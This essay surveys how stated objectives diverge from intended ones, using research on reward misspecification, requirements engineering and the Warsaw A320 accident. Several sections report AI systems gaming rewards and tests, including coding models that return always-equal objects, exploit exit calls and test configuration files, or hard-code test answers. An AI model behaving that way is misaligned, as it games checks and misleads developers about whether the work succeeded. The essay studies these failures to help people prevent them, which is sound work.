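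All this requires evidence about the writer's mind, which the stated objective can't supply. A reward for pressing the left switch is equally consistent with a supervisor who wanted safety but confused the switches and with one who knew the switches and wanted the robot in the unsafe state. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. It splits a person into a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases and false beliefs. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, given a suitable planner. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because someone who competently pursues a goal behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and consistently acts against it, and the two descriptions are about equally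 complex.

An investigator therefore needs other evidence, such as design notes, an interview, or the writer's behaviour in cases where the goal is known. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) uses the last of these. Its algorithm estimates what people think their actions do from their behaviour on tasks with known goals, then uses that estimate to infer what they want on new tasks. Behaviour that looks poor may be nearly optimal given the person's beliefs. The method assumes that people tend to choose actions they expect to work well, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

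### The robot or the room

It isn't obvious whether the supervisor's belief about the left switch is about the robot or the room. If an electrician crossed the wires behind the wall, the supervisor is wrong about the room. If the wires are fine but an engineer built the robot's arm so that the command "press left" moves it to the right-hand switch, the supervisor is wrong about the robot. The transition probabilities combine what the robot does with how the room responds, so they are identical in the two cases and we can't use them to distinguish one from the other.

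This ambiguity is common. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) discusses agents that learn to play video games from images of the screen. Researchers often shrink the images first, and they can count the shrinking as part of the agent or part of its environment. For many algorithms this choice doesn't affect what the agent does, so watching the agent wouldn't reveal where the boundary lies. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) runs into a similar ambiguity in sorting 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour. It separates systems that gamed a training signal from systems that broke the intended constraints of their environment, doing things that developers had thought impossible, but it describes its categories as somewhat overlapping. A developer who thinks a behaviour impossible may be underestimating the agent or overlooking a flaw in the simulator.

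Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries. When a person uses a stick, for example, we can count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings. They think it is unclear which principle should determine where to draw the boundary, but mention one suggested by the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work, which is to choose the most useful description.

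A useful boundary between sources of specification failure points to a remedy, but defining the source by its remedy risks being circular, because the reason for finding the source was to choose a remedy. Under that definition, a mistake is about the room if an electrician should uncross the wires, and about the robot if the manufacturer should fix the arm. Asking which thing someone would repair doesn't help either. A bank's agent can correct a user's false belief about their salary by checking the balance, but the belief is still about the salary, not the agent.

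It seems better to ask where the mistake would happen again. The supervisor's belief about the crossed wires would also mislead a different robot, or a person, who came into the room. If the robot with the faulty arm moved to another room, the supervisor would still be wrong about it. One can work out where a mistake would recur before choosing any repair. This test also gives sensible results for the bank. A user who is wrong about their salary would give a human clerk the same bad instruction, but one who is wrong about when the agent pays will make the mistake again next month, when the salary is on time.

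Some mistakes would disappear if either the robot or the room were different. For example, the robot's gripper may be too wide for the switches in this room. The supervisor is then mistaken about how the robot and the room fit together. A narrower gripper or wider switches would solve the problem, so it matters little whether we label the mistake as one about the robot or one about the room.

### Causes that the four sources leave out

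Sometimes a new fact, a reminder or a different preference would not have changed what the writer meant to state. A supervisor might know that the right switch is the safe one and intend to reward it, but type the 1 next to the wrong switch. Mechergui and Sreedharan explicitly set aside such errors of transcription and communication, including bugs in the code of a reward function. To find the error, the writer needs to reread what they wrote or have someone else test it.

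Faulty inference from true beliefs is harder to dismiss. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel, which ends the task, and 1 point each time it passes a checkpoint on the way. The designer knows that the robot can pass the same checkpoint 30 times before time runs out, and that it will choose whatever earns the most, but never compares the 30 points from the checkpoint with the 10 for delivery. Expectation Alignment places such mistakes in the planning function, which combines what the designer believes about the agent's choices with how well the designer can work out their consequences.

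One can separate the two by giving the writer more time or a simulator, but no new information. If they would then change the objective, the fault was in their reasoning. Faulty reasoning has a good claim to be a fifth source, because it explains why the writer stated the wrong thing and has its own remedy. For example, a trial run would help the designer of the parcel robot, who already knows enough about robots and checkpoints.

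The framework also assumes a single writer with a single expectation set. Two people who share a bank account might jointly tell an agent to manage the money, when one expects it to pay the rent today and the other expects it to keep the cash until Friday. Both may have no false beliefs and have said everything they wanted to say. No policy can meet both expectations, so the failure comes from their disagreement, and correcting either person's beliefs won't resolve it.

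Sometimes the form of the objective causes the failure. Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward function that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Suppose an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, but may choose which. A reward for moving left from one square can't depend on which way the agent moves from the others. So if always moving left and always moving up are both optimal, moving left from some squares and up from others is optimal too. The problem isn't confined to contrived examples. When Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, some were inexpressible under almost every setting they tried. A designer can sometimes solve the problem by adding a memory to the state, which in the grid example would record the direction the agent first chose.

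A designer who knows about such a limit and settles for an imperfect reward is making a deliberate compromise, as is one who leaves out a detail because including it would take too much effort. Neither case is omitted context under the counterfactual test, because no new fact or reminder would change what the designer states.

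## False beliefs about the agent

A writer who misjudges an agent states an objective that would have worked for the agent they had in mind. For example, the bank user expected the chatbot to wait until the 1st, and their instruction would have worked if the chatbot scheduled payments. Writers can be wrong about an agent's abilities and access, how hard it will optimise, or how it interprets what they tell it.

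People can overestimate an agent's abilities, as the tea drinker did when telling the robot to climb a ladder, or underestimate them. Underestimates are more dangerous in a reward function, because designers don't forbid things they think the agent can't do. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained language models to write programs and rewarded them for passing automated tests that the researchers had deliberately left open to cheating. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, so it would always match the right answer. It could also exploit a command that ends the program, or a configuration file that the testing software reads. A developer who thinks a program can only solve the problem or fail would see nothing wrong with these tests. Agents that inherit their user's permissions raise a similar problem,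 since the user may not know everything those permissions allow.

### The boat race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known mistake about how an agent will pursue a reward. OpenAI had included the boat-racing game CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games, and the researchers assumed that the points the game gives for hitting targets would reflect how well the agent raced.

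The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than was possible by completing the course normally.

Krakovna and colleagues (DeepMind, 2020) call the boat race reward a shaping reward, but according to OpenAI it was the game's own score. This matters for finding the source of the failure, because the researchers adopted a rule that someone else had written for human players. Most people who see a course and rival boats will try to finish the race, so the score didn't need to reward them for finishing.

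OpenAI doesn't classify the boat-racing case by source. It can be read as a false belief about the agent, since the researchers expected the agent to pursue a high score by racing, as people do. If a person took over the boat, pursuing the score would again lead to racing, while the agent would exploit reappearing targets in any other game that had them.

The counterfactual test makes this less clear. The researchers already knew that a reinforcement learning agent maximises its score, so telling them that would probably have changed nothing. They would have changed the reward if they had learned a fact about the game, namely that three targets in a lagoon were worth more than the whole course. Most plausibly, they relied on what they expected from watching people, and so never checked whether the layout offered a higher score than racing did.

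### Stronger agents and the same reward

A writer can also judge an agent correctly, only for somebody to replace it later with a stronger one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested how making agents stronger changes their behavior under faulty rewards. They trained agents on nine deliberately faulty rewards in four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, the video game Riverraid, and insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, depending on the environment, and measured each agent against a true reward that it had not trained on.

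The rewards had three types of fault. In a misweighting, the reward covers the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. In an ontological fault, the reward uses the wrong measure for a concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time. In a fault of scope, the reward measures too small an area, as when a city monitors only its motorways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

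| Environment | Fault in the reward | Type | True reward as agents grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Uses speed instead of commuting time | Ontology | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a junction | Scope | Sudden fall |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No fall |
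| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontology | Sudden fall |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No fall |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Ontology | No fall |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontology | Fall, but not sudden |

One of the sudden falls happened on a motorway where cars join from a slip road. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other vehicles slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. This let the many cars on the motorway drive faster, which raised the average speed. But the average commute also got longer, because the passengers on the slip road were stuck. A designer who had seen only the small networks would have had little warning of this behaviour.

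Checking that the reward correlates with the goal wouldn't have given much warning either. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in most cases, including some where optimising the reward harmed the goal. The correlation was usually stronger early in training, so a designer who measures it on a weak agent will tend to overestimate it for a stronger one.

Some of the nine cases are less convincing than others. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units, yet treatment with the larger networks still cost more overall. Some patients would gladly pay more for the lower risk, so whether this is a failure depends on the patient. The researchers also invented the faulty rewards, so the results aren't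 evidence of how often designers make such mistakes.

Later experiments on language models have found both patterns, with optimisation making things worse in some settings and stronger models doing better in others. In Beigi and colleagues' main experiment, a model with 14 billion parameters raised its score on the faulty tests to 0.86. Its score on a complete set of tests peaked at 0.49 around step 100 of training and then fell to 0.12. On a sorting problem, the model at first sorted the list. By step 40 it was returning an object that equals anything, apparently believing this was a correct solution. By step 140 it wrote in its reasoning that it wasn't solving the problem but that the tests would accept the answer.

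*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 large tasks, from a 1,500-line program that reads a data format to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. The agents received a written specification and a set of tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then combined the same features, as real users would. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were much lower. The gap was smaller for stronger models, as measured by a general knowledge test, though no model closed it. The gap also grew with the length of the task. The 90th-percentile gap widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code.

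The results may differ because the coding agents had a written specification. The traffic agents had only the reward, so greater ability could only help them pursue it. A coding agent can also read what the developer wants, and a stronger one is better at understanding and building it. However, Zhao and colleagues' gap doesn't distinguish cheating from incompetence, because a weak model that can't get its features to work together produces the same gap as a capable model that games the tests. Some cases are clearly cheating, such as a "compiler" that was really a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

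These results also illustrate the error about how an agent reads an instruction. A developer who supplies a specification and some tests probably means the tests as a sample of what the specification requires. If the agent treats passing them as the whole task, the developer has misjudged how it reads the request. One could instead call this an execution failure, since the specification did require the features to work together. The classification depends on whether the specification or the tests count as the stated objective, and the developer may never have thought of them as competing.

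*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that among models that handle both images and text, larger ones hacked their rewards less often. However, a model with 32 billion parameters still had a hacking rate of 11.9% under the most favourable combination of reward and data.

### Fitting a reward to one learner

Designers usually find out how an agent responds to a reward by trying one, watching the result and adjusting the reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 24 reinforcement learning practitioners how they had designed their latest reward, and 92% said by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people with training in the field, mostly graduate students, design a reward for a small game.

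In the game, an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its task is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants had to choose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise is an obvious choice that works, but 53% of participants submitted rewards whose optimal policy failed at the task in at least some grid layouts.

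One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty only, 0.3 for being hungry only and 1 for being neither. These rewards look sensible as a ranking of the conditions, but the algorithm adds them up over time, and the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 on most steps. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only about a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of getting there without becoming thirsty, and if it does become thirsty, it has to walk back to the water at −1 a step.

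Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants rated states in this way, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. They consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards. It resembles a false belief about how the agent interprets an instruction, since the participant uses the numbers to compare states and the algorithm adds the numbers up. But the participants had studied reinforcement learning and presumably knew that it sums rewards. One of them said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food, yet submitted a reward of 0.5 for that state. Faulty reasoning from true beliefs seems a better description of that case.

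Trial and error also tied the rewards to particular learning algorithms. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layout, 15 had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant tried a reward with which the standard algorithm DDQN kept the agent fed for 138,092 of a million training steps, but then submitted a different reward, with which DDQN kept the agent fed for 1,031 steps.

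The participants had some reason to fit the reward to the algorithm, since they chose both and the researchers offered a bonus for good results with that combination. Doing so becomes a mistake when somebody reuses the reward with another learner and assumes it describes the task. The study covers only one simple game. Still, in computer experiments on that game, changing only how much the learner discounted later rewards left almost no relationship between the old and new rankings of 5,196 reward functions.

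### Rewarding a step for its own sake

Designers often reward useful steps towards a goal because they imagine an agent that will take each step and move on. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, gives a small example of how badly such rewards can turn out, in which an agent moves between three states. The agent earns nothing in a waiting state, −1 in an intermediate state and a large reward M in the goal state. In the waiting and intermediate states, it can try to move on or stay. Leaving the waiting state takes a long time because each attempt succeeds only with a small probability ε. From the intermediate state, one move takes the agent to the goal, and the next step always returns it to the waiting state.

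Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/50, so the wait lasts 50 steps on average. A full cycle then takes 52 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.37 per step, which is the best the agent can do. The worst it can do is stay in the intermediate state forever, earning −1 per step.

Now suppose the designer gives the intermediate state a reward of M/20 instead of −1, because the agent has to pass through it. With M at 20, this is a reward of 1:

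| Policy | True reward per step | Stated reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep moving | 19/52 ≈ 0.37 | 21/52 ≈ 0.40 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 1 |

An agent that maximises the stated reward stays in the intermediate state, which is the worst possible policy, although the designer valued that state at only a twentieth of the goal. Making the goal more valuable doesn't help, because the reward for the intermediate state grows with it. The agent's choice depends on the average wait, and staying yields more reward whenever that wait exceeds 19 steps. With a wait of 15 steps, a full cycle yields 21/17 ≈ 1.24 per step under the stated reward, so the agent behaves as intended.

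The same reward can be harmless in one environment and disastrous in another. According to Marklund and colleagues, it is dangerous when the agent can't reach the valuable states often and can easily repeat a step that leads to them but is worth little in itself. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level, which ends the game. Agents trained on a reward learned from human feedback stayed at the top of the ladder. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. It earns reward when a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, so it keeps asking for one-minute efforts and never builds up to a cure, after which it could earn nothing more.

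A designer who rewards such a step by hand has misjudged how the agent will pursue the reward. The explanation is different when the reward is learned from people's preferences. People who prefer a clip of an agent climbing the ladder may be thinking about where the ladder leads, but the developers' algorithm treats each preference as a judgement about the clip alone. The developers' false belief is then about the people giving feedback, so correcting beliefs about the agent wouldn't fix the mistake.

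### Misjudging what the agent did

People who rate an agent's behaviour state an objective through their ratings, but they can be wrong about what the agent did. Evaluators approved of the hovering robot hand, for instance, because they thought it had grasped the object. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating such feedback as a rating of what the evaluator thought happened. The approval then counts in favour of grasping, which the evaluator wanted.

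One model represents behaviour as a list of features, such as whether a program is valid and whether it has a security vulnerability. The evaluator gives each feature a value, and the rating is the sum of the values of the features they believe are present. Suppose an evaluator gives 5 points for a valid program and takes off 10 for a vulnerability. They see two valid programs with the same vulnerability but notice it only in one, so they rate that program −5 and the other 5. A learning system that assumes the evaluator saw everything will treat these as conflicting ratings of equivalent programs, and its best estimate for both will be 0. A system that is also given what the evaluator noticed can infer that validity is worth 5 and a vulnerability −10, so both programs should be rated −5.

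This works only because the evaluator noticed one of the vulnerabilities. If they had missed both, their ratings would contain no information about how they value security, and the system might infer that they like vulnerabilities. Lang and Forré prove that one can recover the evaluator's values if the features the evaluator believes they see vary enough across the examples to account for every combination that can really occur. The evaluator can misjudge some examples, but must sometimes notice each kind of problem.

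The system also has to know what the evaluator believed. Lang and Forré show that an approximate model of those beliefs can be enough if it can represent everything the true model can. They suggest building it from a large AI model, perhaps by prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator or by using an earlier, less capable version that might share the evaluator's blind spots. They haven't tested these suggestions, and they note that a model that imitates a person's answers may not represent the person's beliefs internally.

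### Showing the writer what the agent would do

The most direct remedy is to show writers what the agent would do before it acts. They don't have to know beforehand that they hold a false belief, because they can discover it when the agent's behavior surprises them. Watching the boat circle the lagoon for a few seconds would have been enough to expose the mistake, and OpenAI thought that a very small amount of human feedback on the agent's performance might have prevented it from circling.

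A preview helps only if it covers the situations where the agent will go wrong. In Booth and colleagues' game, 25 of the 30 submitted rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 also worked when they were in opposite corners. Someone who previewed the agent in only the first layout would have approved 11 faulty rewards. Choosing better situations requires either some idea of what might go wrong or a method that searches for layouts where the reward encourages behaviour its writer doesn't want.

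The writer must also be able to judge what they see. The robot hand looked right on video, and nobody can review a 110,000-line kernel by reading it. The preview has to show the results of the agent's actions as well as the actions themselves, because the supervisor who confused the two switches would object to a robot that planned to press the correct one. This requires a simulator or prediction that is accurate about the results. If the simulator contains the same mistake as the writer's beliefs, the preview will confirm that mistake.

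### Testing the objective again

Developers need to retest a reward that worked with one agent when they train a stronger agent or switch algorithms. The test requires a measure of the intended result that the agent doesn't optimise. Zhao and colleagues could write hidden tests because the specification already settled how the features should work together. When the goal is political acceptability or a patient's wellbeing, such a measure may be expensive or not exist, which is often why the designer used a proxy.

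Pan and colleagues compared each new agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had checked, and raised an alarm if the two differed too much. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing scores 50%. One detector scored 88% on the COVID agents but 57% on traffic agents trained with the fault of scope, and every detector they tried scored below 60% in at least one test. Different behavior is an imperfect sign of a bad agent, because an agent that is better than the checked one also behaves differently.

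Developers also need to repeat the tests on longer tasks, even with the same model. In SpecBench, the largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks of under 10,000 lines but reached 100 on tasks of over 25,000 lines. Passing a new test also doesn't prove that the agent has lost the ability to cheat. When Beigi and colleagues switched a model to an accurate reward, it mostly stopped exploiting the tests, but it could still explain how to exploit them and quickly resumed when the faulty reward returned. Most usefully for testers, they found that asking models during training how to exploit the tests predicted later cheating, even while visible cheating was still rare.

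### Asking on the assumption that the writer is wrong

Mechergui and Sreedharan's tea-making paper offers a remedy that doesn't require the writer to learn anything about the agent. The user asks for tea and gives the robot a plan to fetch the ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. The robot can't climb, but it can simulate the plan as the user imagines it and find the outcome the user expects. That outcome must include everything the user wants, although it may also include incidental details, such as the position of the ladder.

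If the robot can bring about the whole situation in its own way, it does so without asking anything. Otherwise it asks about one fact at a time, such as whether the user cares that it uses the ladder. It stops asking when it has a plan that achieves everything the user has confirmed and everything it hasn't asked about, or when it finds that it can't give the user what they want.

The robot decides what to ask partly by considering which goals would explain the plan. It gives each fact f a weight, where cost is the number of actions and β (beta) reflects how reliably the user chooses efficient plans:

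weight of f = e^(−β × |cost of the user's plan − cost of the cheapest plan that also achieves f|)

The user's plan takes five actions. Suppose the user believes the robot could make tea with the nearest leaves in two. If any tea would do, the trip up the ladder is hard to explain. If the user wanted good leaves, five actions may be the shortest way to get them. With β = 1, the good leaves have a weight of 1, while a fact that the two-action plan would also achieve has a weight of e⁻³, or about 0.05. Using the ladder also has a weight of 1 because the plan alone doesn't show whether the user values the ladder or only what is at the top of it, so the robot has to ask.

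Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 standard planning problems with simulated users. They removed one item from each goal and some of the rules from the user's picture of the robot. In 13 of the problems, the robot didn't need to ask any questions. The method saved few questions in a block-stacking domain, where the robot asked an average of 6.4 of 7 possible questions in one problem. In the tea example, it asked an average of 4.2 questions.

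The method depends on strong assumptions. The user must supply a plan that would achieve their real goal if the robot were as they imagine it, and must answer every question correctly. The robot must also already know how the user pictures it. This last requirement is the hardest to meet, and it also limits Lang and Forré's proposal. If the robot is wrong about the user's picture, its simulation of the plan may end in a situation that lacks something the user wanted. The robot will then never ask about the missing item, because it only asks about things it thinks the user expected.

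## False beliefs about the world

A writer can understand an agent perfectly and still state the wrong objective, because a stated objective brings about the intended result only if certain facts hold. For example, the bank user understood the agent but wrongly believed that their salary had arrived. Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system should achieve, has a precise account of this problem.

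### What a specification takes for granted

Pamela Zave developed this account with Michael Jackson in the 1990s, most fully in their 1997 paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. She recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they better understood basic issues such as what it means to refine a requirement.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates three kinds of statement. A requirement (R) describes what the customer wants to be true in the environment, meaning the part of the world the machine will affect. A specification (S) describes what the machine must do, and mentions only things the machine can sense or control. Environment assertions (E) describe what is true of the environment whatever the machine does. Jackson writes the relationship between them as

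E, S ⊢ R

which means that the requirement follows logically from the specification together with the environment assertions. The requirement corresponds to the intended objective and the specification to the stated one. If an environment assertion is false, the machine can meet its specification perfectly and the customer may still not get what they wanted.

Jackson's main example is a lift that has to stop level with a floor. The machine can't sense the car's exact position, but it can switch the motor on and off and read a sensor that comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor. Jackson assumes that the car rises 8 inches after the motor stops. The machine switches the motor off when the sensor comes on, so the car should stop a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the car actually rises 10 inches, perhaps because a brake has worn, it stops 1.75 inches too high. The control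 program has no bug, so someone who read only the program would find nothing to correct.

The false assertion may concern something that seems unrelated to the task. Axel van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* uses the example of a car that releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up. This works if the engine speeds up only when the driver wants to move off, but the engine also speeds up when the air conditioner starts. If a driver parks on a hill and turns on the air conditioning, the car could roll away.

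Environment assertions describe the world as it will be once the machine is running, so some of them are predictions. Jackson warns that a new system can change traffic patterns and people's habits in ways that are hard to foresee. Suppose a city rewards a routing system for sending cars down a quiet street, and the system fills that street with cars. The planners were right about the street when they wrote the reward, but they assumed it would stay quiet. They still want short journeys, so their mistake is about the world rather than their goal.

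### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain as a storm front crossed the airport. It ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond it. A pilot and a passenger died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes in detail the rule that controlled the aircraft's braking.

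An A320 slows down partly with ground spoilers, which are wing panels that reduce lift, and thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards. Both are dangerous in the air, so the aircraft's computers release them only after a landing. The spoilers could deploy only if each main landing gear leg carried at least 6,300 kg or the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers could deploy only if both legs carried that load. The crew couldn't override either condition.

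In Jackson's terms, the requirement was that the crew could use these devices once the aircraft had landed and at no other time. The specification was the rule about load and wheel speed. This rule satisfies the requirement only if an aircraft that has landed soon presses down on both legs or spins up both sets of wheels.

At Warsaw, the aircraft's spoilers and thrust reversers did not work for the first nine seconds after touchdown. The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and had added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed if the runway was long enough. They also banked right against a crosswind. But the wind had shifted, giving them a tailwind of 18 knots at touchdown, well above the aircraft's limit of 10. The right landing gear touched the runway 770 metres from its start, while the wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's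 weight. The spoilers and reversers began to work only when the left landing gear touched, at 1,525 metres. The wheel brakes, which had a separate activation condition, started about four seconds later because the tyres were sliding on water.

The aircraft covered about 755 metres in those nine seconds. The commission estimated that it would have needed about 310 metres beyond the end of the runway to stop, so the delay was long enough to matter. But the commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and said that the braking system's design had also affected their actions. Höhl and Ladkin (1997) reanalysed the accident by asking, for each factor, whether what followed would still have happened without it. They concluded that the braking rule was one necessary factor among many, including the position of the embankment and the state of the runway surface. They also concluded that commentators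 who treated the rule as the main cause were probably wrong.

Unlike Höhl and Ladkin's question, which is about the accident, the counterfactual test for a specification failure is whether the designers would have written a different rule if they had known that an aircraft could land like this. If so, the source was a false belief about the world. But they may have known it and accepted a rare delay to prevent the devices from working in flight, which would make the rule a deliberate compromise. The commission's findings don't cover what the designers believed, so a false belief is a plausible but unproven explanation.

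### The walker that slid

The same kind of mistake occurs in simulations. The simulated robot that slid along the ground instead of walking comes from a 2019 demonstration by Code Bullet, who makes videos about programming. If the reward was for moving forwards, as is common in such tasks, it matched the intention only if a body with legs had to walk to get anywhere, which was false under the simulator's physics.

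Krakovna and colleagues argue that such cases matter even though the real world has no simulator bugs. They call the underlying problem "a failure of abstraction", meaning that the designer reasons about a simplified picture of the world the agent acts in. Their example outside simulators is the traffic system with the supposedly bug-free software.

The traffic system is hypothetical, but the Warsaw accident shows that a rule can depend on a false assumption about the physical world too. No one at Warsaw was looking for a gap in the rule, and only an unusual combination of weather, speed and bank angle exposed it. An agent in training tries many behaviours and keeps the ones that earn reward, so it is much more likely to find a false assumption it can exploit.

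The walker's designer was probably wrong about the world rather than the agent. Any other learner could have discovered sliding in that simulator, and the same learner would have had to do something else in an accurate one. It is harder to tell whether the designer held a false belief or left something out, because such assumptions often go unstated. We can use the counterfactual test to decide, by asking what the designer needed. A designer who didn't know that the physics allowed sliding needed a new fact, so the failure would count as a false belief. The designers of the traffic system presumably know that software has bugs, so a reminder might be enough, in which case their failure would count as omitted context.

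### Asking only when the facts get in the way

Krakovna and colleagues ask whether one could build agents that correct a designer's false assumptions instead of exploiting them. Mechergui and Sreedharan propose an algorithm that does this in small environments. It requires the robot to know both the real map and the map the designer has in mind, and it considers only expectations about which places the robot should reach and which it should never enter.

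Suppose a robot has to take medicine from the study to the bedroom. Its owner gives it a reward of 1 for reaching the bedroom, and discounting makes shorter routes worth more. The owner expects the robot to take the shortest route, through the hall, not knowing that boxes are blocking it. The next shortest route goes through the nursery, where a baby is asleep, and a longer one goes through the kitchen. If the robot maximises its reward, it will go through the nursery and wake the baby.

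The algorithm starts with the owner's map, on which every optimal route goes through the hall to the bedroom. The owner was happy with the reward, so they must have been happy with every route they thought it might produce. The robot can therefore rule out that the owner wants it to avoid any room on those routes. The algorithm lists the rooms that no optimal route enters, here the nursery and the kitchen, as places the owner may want avoided, and the rooms that every optimal route enters, the hall and the bedroom, as places the owner may want reached. Both lists will usually be too long. Mechergui and Sreedharan build the lists from routes rather than from high and low rewards because people also reward useful steps, and say nothing about places they think the robot is certain to reach or certain to miss.

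Next, the robot looks for a policy on the real map that reaches everything on one list and avoids everything on the other. If it finds one, it acts without asking. Here it finds none, because it can't enter the hall and has to pass through either the nursery or the kitchen. The algorithm then lets a policy break items on the lists for a penalty, finds the policy with the lowest total penalty, and asks about the items that policy breaks. It might ask whether it needs to enter the hall and whether it should avoid the nursery. The owner says that it doesn't need to enter the hall but should avoid the nursery. The robot crosses the hall off, treats the nursery as forbidden and searches again. Now only the kitchen is in the way, so it asks about the kitchen, learns that the owner doesn't mind, and goes that way. If no policy had satisfied everything the owner confirmed, the robot would have stopped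 and recognised that it couldn't do what the owner wanted.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm in five kinds of grid world, each in four sizes, with five random layouts per size. In each one the simulated person had a wrong map. The averages for the largest grids were:

| Grid world | What the person has wrong | Size | Questions | Time (seconds) | Expectations the baseline broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
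| Walkway | Doesn't know about a moving walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | Where the obstacles are | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | Which doors the robot may use | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | Where the different kinds of ground are | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | Which paths are open | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

In the worst case, the robot asked about 14 of the 121 squares. An older method for asking about side effects solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. The newer algorithm violated no expectations, which its design guarantees as long as its assumptions hold.

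The baseline in the last column is inverse reward design with most of the method removed. Mechergui and Sreedharan skipped the step that computes the probability of each possible true reward. They gave the baseline their own two lists, assigning a high reward to every place on one and a negative reward to every place on the other. The baseline also couldn't ask questions. The comparison therefore shows that treating every guess on the lists as a real wish goes wrong, but it provides little evidence about how well full inverse reward design would do. The baseline's very short running times also exclude the time needed to compute the lists.

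The reasoning behind the lists depends on the owner having thought the task through. Suppose the nursery and hall routes were equally short on the owner's map, and the owner forgot about the baby. The algorithm would conclude that the nursery can't be forbidden and send the robot through it without asking. Mechergui and Sreedharan also describe a version for people who don't always foresee the best route. This version puts more places on the lists, so it would probably ask more questions.

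### Language models and a false starting point

Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether language models could do this kind of reasoning without a special algorithm. They generated 500 planning problems, 100 in each of five standard domains: stacking blocks (Blocksworld), making and serving sandwiches (Childsnack), delivering packages by lorry (Driverlog), exploring with rovers (Rovers) and taking pictures with satellites (Satellite). They removed some of the goals from the robot's copy of each problem and gave the person two to four false beliefs about the starting situation. The person's plan worked only if those beliefs were true.

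The models received both versions of the problem and the person's plan, and had to name all the person's goals. In one Blocksworld example, the robot knows only that block 5 should go on block 1, while the person also wants it to put block 3 on block 4 and hold block 2. An answer counted as fully correct only if it named every goal and added no others.

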